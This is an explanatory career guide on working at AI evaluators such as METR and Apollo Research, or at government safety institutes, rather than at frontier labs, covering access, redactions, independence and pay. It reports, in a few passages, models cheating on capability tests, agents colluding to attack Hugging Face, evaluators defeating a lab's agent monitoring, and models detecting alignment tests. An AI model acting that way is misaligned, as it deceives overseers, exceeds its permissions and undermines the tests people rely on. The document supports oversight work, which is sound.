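# Working at a third-party AI evaluator or government safety institute instead of a frontier lab

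## What do outside evaluators and government safety institutes do?

Third-party AI evaluators and government safety institutes test advanced AI systems and check developers' safety claims, but do not build such systems themselves. The developers are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A third-party evaluator is a private charity or company that usually works with a lab by agreement. A government safety institute is part of a state and also advises officials on what the test results mean. For someone who wants to work on AI safety, both are alternatives to joining a lab's own safety team.

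The most important employers here are two private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They differ considerably in what they study, and even more in who funds them.

### METR and Apollo Research

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 as ARC Evals, and it became a separate charity in December 2023, according to Wikipedia's *METR* article. It mainly studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In autumn 2026 its site listed 27 technical staff and six operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff.

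METR is funded mostly by donations. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and UK AISI, so one of the four employers helps to fund another. A contract to give technical help to the European AI Office brings in a little more. METR takes no money from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations made by frontier-lab employees or at their direction. The rule on employees used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes described METR as open to gifts from individual lab staff if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR does accept free tokens from the labs, meaning free use of models that other customers pay for by the amount of text processed. A single investigation in August 2026 used about $400,000 worth.

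Apollo Research focuses more narrowly on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The London organisation announced itself in May 2023 and opened a San Francisco office in 2026. It began as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money and legal matters for a project without its own charitable status. In December 2024 it was still looking for philanthropists to commit seven-figure sums every year, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

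That changed in January 2026, when Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) announced a first round of venture investment, led by the firm 50Y, and a separate product team. Philanthropy still funds part of its governance work and some of its research. Its product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour. According to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, Watcher was processing trillions of tokens a month for business users by December 2026.

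Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for, including developers, to pay fair market value, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it takes no grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer do not take part in that developer's evaluation. Unlike METR, which does not charge for its assessments, Apollo argues that evaluators should be paid a fair price, as they would be in a mature industry.

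### The two government institutes

UK AISI has been building its evaluation team since November 2023, first as the AI Safety Institute and since 14 February 2025 as the AI Security Institute. It is part of the British government and has an office in central London, with desks for some posts in other cities such as Edinburgh and Bristol. In a mid-2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the institute calls itself the largest and best-funded team in the world working on advanced AI risks. Its work is wide-ranging. In July 2026 alone, it published on cheating by models during tests, on attempts to defeat the labs' internal monitoring systems, and on the hacking ability of Kimi K3, which it assessed with CAISI.

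The American institute has changed more than any of the others. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It drafted safety guidelines and, jointly with its British counterpart, tested a model before release. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI. In autumn 2026, an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

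The remit changed along with the names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as it stood in November 2026, describes the centre as the industry's main point of contact in the US government. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers to national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign adversaries' models, looks for backdoors in them, and represents the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The list of risks does not include loss of control, where METR spends most of its effort, although by December 2026 the centre had published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. A researcher mainly worried about misaligned AI would find less work on it here than at the other three.

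CAISI had six technical teams in April 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, working on subjects including agent security, cyber, and chemical and biological risks. It also leads a taskforce that, according to NIST, drew people from more than ten agencies as of May 2026.

CAISI's leadership has been unsteady. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the director, Collin Burns, lost the post in April 2026 after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

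### Building tests and running them

Evaluators do much of their work before a new model arrives, because they have to write the tasks they will test it on. For METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, staff collect software tasks, record how long skilled people need for each, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

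Such tests become too easy as models improve, so evaluators have to keep writing new ones. With the research group Epoch AI, METR built MirrorCode, in which an agent must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could already finish versions in the spring of 2026 that would take a person weeks. METR has also set eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Engineers build the platforms that handle thousands of test runs at once. UK AISI divides its jobs in a similar way. Research scientists design experiments and write up the evidence, while research engineers build the systems. Both must be able to direct AI agents and check their work.

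Evaluators then run the tests on particular models, often before the developer releases them. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen METR reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced twelve in partnership with developers and the other three, all on Chinese models, without the developers' involvement.

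### One evaluation from access to publication

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows what such a job involves. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its own coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR project. The published account, METR (2026), does not include the date METR first got access or the number of hours its staff spent.

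METR started with its standard set of software tasks and ran into trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids; in one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Staff therefore had to find the cheating and decide how to score it, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision:

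| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Its staff relied instead on their own judgement, the long-run trend in AI capabilities, and benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company under evaluation. They concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, and they did not expect it to automate AI research fully or to reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

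METR also took some comfort from the misbehaviour, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company and OpenAI had told METR about them. This suggested that more serious tendencies would also come to light. A later model with fewer recorded incidents might worry METR more, since training could have taught it to avoid detection. METR added that a conventional pre-release test can't settle whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to a lab's internal systems.

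OpenAI's communications and legal staff then reviewed the post, which they had the right to approve. METR published it on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI opened the model to a group of trusted partners, according to R&D World. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* (2026).

### Reviews, investigations and advice

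Some assignments involve more reading than testing, such as checking the risk reports in which labs now argue that a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work that people entrust to it. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a 3 March revision, and published both reviews on 12 March. METR also reviewed an Anthropic report on the danger that models might automate AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of its own internal review. METR (2026) published this review in May, again in two versions, the second of which covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. UK AISI's researchers do similar reviews, in some cases before a lab decides whether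 to release a model.

METR has also begun to assess whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which of their secrets it could include. The public report concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it hard to shut down.

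Investigating an incident is faster and messier. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test found a way to exchange messages and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and the report came out on 26 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes as often unreliable. The report ran to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

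The rest of the work is advising governments. For a UK AISI researcher, this can mean explaining a technical finding to officials who have never trained a model. CAISI's staff write guidance, such as a draft on measuring how much AI helps a person carry out a harmful task, which was open for comment in December 2026. Private evaluators also do some of this work. UK AISI once hired Apollo to develop tests for deception, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified before the US Senate in September 2026.

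### The difference from safety work inside a lab

A lab's safety team also writes tests, reads transcripts and looks for misbehaviour, but it can change the model too. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) presents its joint tests with Apollo for scheming, along with an early method for reducing it. Apollo could help to design the tests and study the results, but only OpenAI could train its models differently. Likewise, only the lab can monitor agents inside the company or decide not to train a model's chain of thought to look innocent, a practice that METR praised in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's plans for repair were outside METR's scope.

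Outside evaluators have usually received models only after training ended. Apollo Research's *Our blog* argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Lab staff can examine a model during training, when a fix may be easier.

The two kinds of job have begun to overlap. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. In November 2026 Apollo Research described a pilot in which six evaluators spent four months examining training, testing and internal use at OpenAI. Even in these arrangements, the lab has to fix the weaknesses that evaluators find. Outside staff can also compare companies, which lab employees can seldom do. UK AISI's researchers, for example, have reasoning traces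 from several labs and can examine whose models are becoming harder to monitor.

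## How much can outside evaluators see, and how freely can they publish?

Outside evaluators see what a frontier lab agrees to show them. METR's access has grown from early versions of a model in 2023 to desks inside Anthropic in late 2026. Its freedom to publish has grown less steadily, because each agreement sets its own terms. Many agreements include a redaction right, which lets the lab remove non-public information from the published report.

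### From early pilots to a desk at Anthropic

METR first tested frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, under non-disclosure agreements. In a 2024 post, METR asked people not to call these tests audits. It had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect whether a model was released. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI supplied several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one it released, which was better at solving problems. METR also could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further) to see what else it could do.

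Labs shared more with evaluators in 2025. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk that year, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Redactions could be minor. According to METR's Lucas Sato, those in METR's report on GPT-5 covered details of an "assurance checklist", some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and none of them affected the conclusions.

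METR had more control over publishing the *Frontier Risk Report* of early 2026 than it had under some earlier agreements, which required a company's approval to publish. None of the four participating companies could veto the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits after their comments.

METR described the companies' other powers in a footnote. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some supporting detail was removed without a note.

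Labs have still sometimes held a veto over what outside evaluators publish. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic gave outside evaluators the most access. On 15 October 2026, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". This is an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

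Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It says an evaluator can study that material and publish a reasoned conclusion. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It's working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

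### The November 2026 assessment

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the best example of what close access produces. METR began it on 12 August 2026, two months before Anthropic's announcement, and finished on 29 October. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

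METR saw a great deal that a lab would normally keep secret. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's results. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it expected, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR worked from records and interviews for this study and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

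METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimates from it:

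| Analysis of the index | Pace since October 2025, relative to earlier |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and again stresses its uncertainty.

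These results differed slightly from Anthropic's own account. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote there that its central estimate was just under two and more likely too high than too low, but that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

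The wording mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up its research. In a separate report published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect that they had.

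METR could publish these conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it had cut confidential material that might speed up rival labs. That is a serious reason, since competitors could copy the methods described in a detailed account, but Anthropic was applying it to evidence about itself.

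METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

As a result, outsiders can only partly check the report. They can question METR's use of the index, for instance, but not its analysis of possible bottlenecks to faster progress, which Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could print. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and he wants Congress to obtain the full version. METR is more cautious about the hidden evidence, saying that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations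 were significantly unsure what to make of it.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued for a higher standard in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that outsiders should have to trust evaluators to be honest, but not to judge hard scientific questions correctly. Published evidence lets other scientists form their own view and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. Cotra thought METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this standard. The November assessment fell further short of it, although METR had spent far longer inside the company.

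### What staff can say

Confidentiality rules cover much more of an individual researcher's work than the published report. METR has described its rules as of 17 February 2026, which sort information into six levels, from public to restricted within METR itself. Only the people evaluating an unreleased model can see its output or know which lab it came from. Everyone else hears a codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

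The rules also cover what staff say about labs elsewhere. Staff may say that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that one model scored higher than another in METR's tests. Outside official communication, they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no lab has anything close to a certain capability, because listeners might think these are based on inside knowledge. METR also warns staff against betting in public prediction markets on subjects they may have private information about.

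Labs have practical reasons to want such rules. METR had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later searched METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### How far dependence affects judgement

Companies can influence an evaluator without threatening it. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the *Frontier Risk Report*. Because of that need, METR offered companies a silent exit and was less willing to contest redactions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

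A careful writer might cut such a claim anyway. But METR might have kept an equally weak claim if it flattered the company, and readers can't find out whether it would have. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

METR has nonetheless criticized Anthropic publicly. In May 2026, it wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than ever. This is one case, and METR had accepted the company's main conclusion, but it suggests that public criticism does not always end the relationship.

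SE Gyges made a broader case against METR's independence in "Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?" (September 2026). Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access and gives it free tokens, that METR has a small staff, and that the two organizations share funders and social ties.

The criticism about access is largely right. Under the approach METR published in October 2026, it can at least disclose that a company has used its right to redact. Anthropic has also announced the embedded team publicly, so it would be harder to end that arrangement unnoticed than to leave the *Frontier Risk Report* pilot. But METR still needs the company's consent, and Anthropic could refuse particular requests in the November assessment.

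The tokens seem a smaller problem. METR could probably pay for many of them itself, since it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The $400,000 worth it used in one investigation is less than 1% of that. METR depends on the labs most for access to unreleased models and internal records, which donors' money can't buy.

The new money should also help METR hire, but two and a half full-time staff is still a small team for judging the pace of research at a frontier lab. No second team has checked the redacted evidence. Anthropic's other evaluators may eventually do so, although a company with several evaluators can also favour the least demanding one.

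METR's conflict-of-interest policy partly addresses the charge about funders and social ties. METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. It bans gifts from frontier-lab employees, but that alone doesn't rule out donors with other interests in AI companies. Disclosure lets readers take the influence of friendships into account but doesn't remove it, and METR can only disclose the conflicts it recognises.

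*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that labs usually grant deep access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence what an evaluator studies and when it publishes. It recommends compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. It also recommends a waiting period for people who move between labs and auditors in either direction, which would restrict the later job choices of anyone who starts at either. Several contributors work at METR or Apollo Research, which would probably gain business from more auditing but would also have to follow these rules.

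The same proposal would partly address the problem of redactions. An auditor would publish a summary but give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, so the auditor and the company's managers would not be the only people able to see the evidence.

### Whether government institutes stand differently

CAISI also works with developers through voluntary agreements, but the government behind it has powers that METR lacks. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) describes the government pressure that accompanied it. On 12 June, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most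 advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

This power has not made the process more open. The Information reported that in early November 2026 the administration was refusing to release details about the testing framework. A CAISI researcher may contribute to a much more important decision than a METR researcher does, while the public learns less about how the government made it.

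UK AISI has recently published more about its tests of unreleased models. Its "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026) reports on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The result is awkward for Anthropic and anyone else who relies on such tests, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently when it isn't.

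Government staff have less reason to worry that upsetting a lab will hurt their employer's budget, but they answer to politicians. CAISI lost a director over the director's past work for Anthropic, which is a warning to anyone who hopes to move there from a lab. CAISI must also oppose "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad, and that duty is in tension with its job of testing the technology impartially. At UK AISI, a change of minister or policy could alter what staff study.

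### What pledges and audit laws change

Until recently, a lab could choose not to have an outside evaluator. According to Anthropic, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The accord is voluntary, and agreeing to hire an auditor doesn't commit a company to letting the auditor see everything or publish freely.

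Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. Once the audits start, a developer covered by the law can't quietly withdraw, as it could from METR's pilot. An auditor's independence will still depend on who chooses and pays it, and on how much of the evidence the developer can keep out of public view.

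## What does the choice mean for pay and later career?

The biggest financial difference between METR and a frontier lab is stock. METR's salaries are now close to the labs' salaries, but METR is a charity and has no shares to give its staff. Government pays much less, and a mid-level researcher at UK AISI earns well under half of a typical METR salary.

### Advertised salaries

METR's job listings in June 2026 included two technical posts (METR, 2026), and METR added a better-paid one, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, in late August. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recruited scientists in spring 2026 (*Research Scientist, AISI*) and engineers in June (*Research Engineer*).

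| Post | Date | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| METR, cloud infrastructure engineer | June 2026 | $285,548 to $428,581 |
| METR, member of technical staff | June 2026 | $285,548 to $503,116 |
| METR, cyberforensics investigator | August 2026 | $402,048 to $578,583 |
| AI Security Institute, research scientist | Spring 2026 | £85,000 to £135,000 |
| AI Security Institute, research engineer | June 2026 | £65,000 to £145,000 |

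METR has raised its pay quickly. In 2024, it offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. Earlier in 2026, it offered $250,000 to $450,000 to researchers who would also manage a team, according to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. METR is open to paying exceptional researchers well above its range.

Business Insider reported the $503,000 ceiling in August 2026. A Chinese summary of its article, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), describes METR's salaries as similar to the companies', but without the stock. METR's *Careers* makes the same claim about base pay. An OpenAI advertisement from December 2025 gives that claim some support. It offered $555,000 plus equity for a head of preparedness, a much more senior job than METR's investigator post but with a salary inside the same range. METR's range is wide, so it is still worth comparing a real lab offer with a METR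 one. California requires all but the smallest employers to include a salary range in their advertisements, so lab salaries are easy to look up, though the range doesn't have to include stock.

UK AISI's salary figures combine a civil-service base with a "technical allowance" that can be about as large as the base. According to the June advertisement, the employer also contributes 28.97% of the base, but not of the allowance, to a pension. A Level 5 engineer earning £105,000 to £115,000 in total has a base of £61,620, so the pension contribution is about £17,850 a year. The spring advertisement, however, listed a contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97% of the whole salary. On the base alone it would be about £12,300, so it is worth asking which figure applies. New entrants normally start at the bottom of their pay band.

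Federal pay rules, which apply to CAISI's staff, capped most civil-service salaries at $195,200 in 2025, including the supplement for expensive cities. A few special hiring routes allow more. METR's lowest advertised technical salary is about $90,000 above that cap.

Unlike the other three, Apollo can offer staff shares because it is a company with venture investors. The value of those shares would depend on sales of Watcher and Apollo's other products, and a candidate should treat them as cautiously as stock in any young company.

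### Four years of pay, as an illustration

Labs usually grant stock that passes to the employee in stages, often over four years. While the company is private, employees can generally sell their stock only when the company allows it. The stock's value when the offer is made may therefore be a poor guide to what an employee eventually gets.

Suppose a lab offers a salary of $400,000 and stock worth $1.2 million when granted, which vests evenly over four years. This salary and grant are invented round numbers. METR offers the same salary, close to the middle of its June range, and UK AISI offers £110,000, the middle of Level 5. The comparison assumes no pay rises and an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound. All figures are before tax and exclude pensions.

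| Job | Salary over four years | Stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, stock worth nothing | $1.6 million | $0 | $1.6 million |
| Lab, stock at grant value | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | $2.8 million |
| Lab, stock at three times grant value | $1.6 million | $3.6 million | $5.2 million |
| METR | $1.6 million | None | $1.6 million |
| UK AISI | $594,000 | None | $594,000 |

The lab and METR would pay the same only if the stock became worthless and the salaries were equal. If METR paid $50,000 a year less, the lab employee would be $200,000 ahead after four years even with worthless stock. Someone who left the lab for METR after two years would keep half of the stock grant and give up the other half.

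UK AISI's pension contributions would add about $96,000 over the four years, but its total would still be less than half of METR's. The comparison is a little unfair to the institute because its job is in London and the other two are in California. For a researcher who plans to stay in Britain, an offer from a lab's London office would be a better comparison than the lab figures used here.

Someone who owns lab stock may not be able to keep it and do the job they want. Apollo's staff can't evaluate a developer in which they have a financial interest. METR applies a more general test. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), by Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluators' independence, quotes METR's policy, under which METR writes down the full details of a potential conflict and asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew them would have materially less trust in the assessment.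 A large holding in Anthropic could easily fail that test for an assessment of Anthropic. A candidate should find out before resigning whether METR would want the shares sold or would only keep their owner off that company's work. The same question arises at CAISI, because US law bars federal employees, with limited exceptions, from official work that affects their own financial interests.

### Applications, visas and clearance

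METR relies heavily on samples of a candidate's work. Its hiring process can include a coding screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial of about two days. METR pays candidates for the tests and the trial, subject to visa restrictions, and covers travel. The trial used to be much longer, at one to four weeks according to a general application form that METR first posted in 2023. The shorter trial is far easier to fit around a full-time job.

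Applicants should write their own applications. According to METR's *Privacy Notice*, METR runs attachments through Pangram, which detects AI-written text. For some roles, it gives low priority to applications that Pangram scores as almost entirely AI-generated, though candidates can email to ask for a human reader. Some coding tests also record the candidate's webcam and screen and require photo identification. UK AISI allows applicants to use AI as long as their examples are true and from their own experience.

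UK AISI sifts CVs and personal statements before interviewing. Candidates who narrowly miss the standard may get an offer at a lower grade, and the institute keeps a reserve list for 12 months.

Nationality matters more in government. METR's technical staff work in Berkeley three to five days a week, and METR can probably sponsor an H-1B work visa. As a nonprofit, it doesn't have to enter the annual visa lottery, an advantage over a lab for anyone who needs that visa. UK AISI's rules vary between hiring campaigns. The spring research scientist posts were broadly open to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and some other Europeans and Turks with existing rights there, and the institute couldn't sponsor visas. For the June engineering post, it encouraged people of any nationality to apply. US federal agencies, including NIST, normally hire only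 American citizens as employees.

New staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) must pass a criminal record check and the government's baseline security screening. For the June post, AISI also strongly preferred people who were eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which is a higher level of vetting. Some AISI jobs require vetting above that level.

### Skills, publications and contacts

Only a lab can give a researcher direct experience of training a frontier model. METR's main research vacancy in June was on the team that runs its evaluations, and METR wanted software engineering and practical research skills for the role more than research science. A few years of that work would prepare someone well for a lab's evaluation or monitoring team, but less well for a job designing training methods.

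Embedded assessments have narrowed the gap somewhat. METR's cyberforensics investigators spend up to several weeks at a time inside a lab, usually with one to four colleagues, and reconstruct what its AI agents did. They learn how the lab trains, deploys and monitors its models, though they don't make the decisions. Unlike lab employees, they may also see several labs in a year.

Outside evaluators have enough computing power for testing. UK AISI promises its engineers "ample compute" and access to several unreleased models, and METR's systems run many thousands of isolated test environments at once. Research that needs a large training run is still much easier to do at a lab.

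Small organisations offer fewer management jobs than labs, but they also have fewer people competing for them and can give staff responsibility early. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界. Its research managers judge work on a range of problems and report to the leadership, and it has a budget for management coaching. UK AISI expects its research scientists to lead research agendas and mentor junior colleagues.

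UK AISI is probably the best of these employers for building an academic publication record. It expects research scientists to publish technical reports and papers, and its engineers can pursue research without pressure to support a product. METR also publishes often, but its most unusual work can be the hardest to show future employers. For example, an analyst who worked on the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment can list the project on a CV but can't share the analysis.

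Confidentiality also limits references. Under the rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), a colleague on another project won't know enough about work on an unreleased model to describe it to a prospective employer. Lab researchers have the same difficulty with unpublished work, so confidentiality is more a reason to choose projects carefully than to prefer a lab. Anyone can examine open-source software such as Inspect, the British government's testing toolkit, which METR uses to run its own evaluations.

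UK AISI has the clearest advantage for contacts in government. Its staff work with the Prime Minister's AI Adviser and have direct lines to the Prime Minister's office. METR's researchers get some government contact too, because governments, as well as companies and religious groups, have asked METR for help in understanding AI progress. A good reputation with labs doesn't always carry over to government, as Collin Burns's removal as CAISI's director showed.

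### Moves in both directions

Several people have left labs for evaluators. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR. The economist Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR in 2025. In September 2026, Benton announced a move to METR two weeks after leaving Anthropic (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). UK AISI has hired senior researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

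People also move from evaluators to labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026) reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, with links to METR's own disclosures, that one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November 2026 assessment of the company. Labs evidently value evaluators' skills enough to recruit them, at least sometimes. These cases don't show how often evaluators get such offers or how many want one but never get it.

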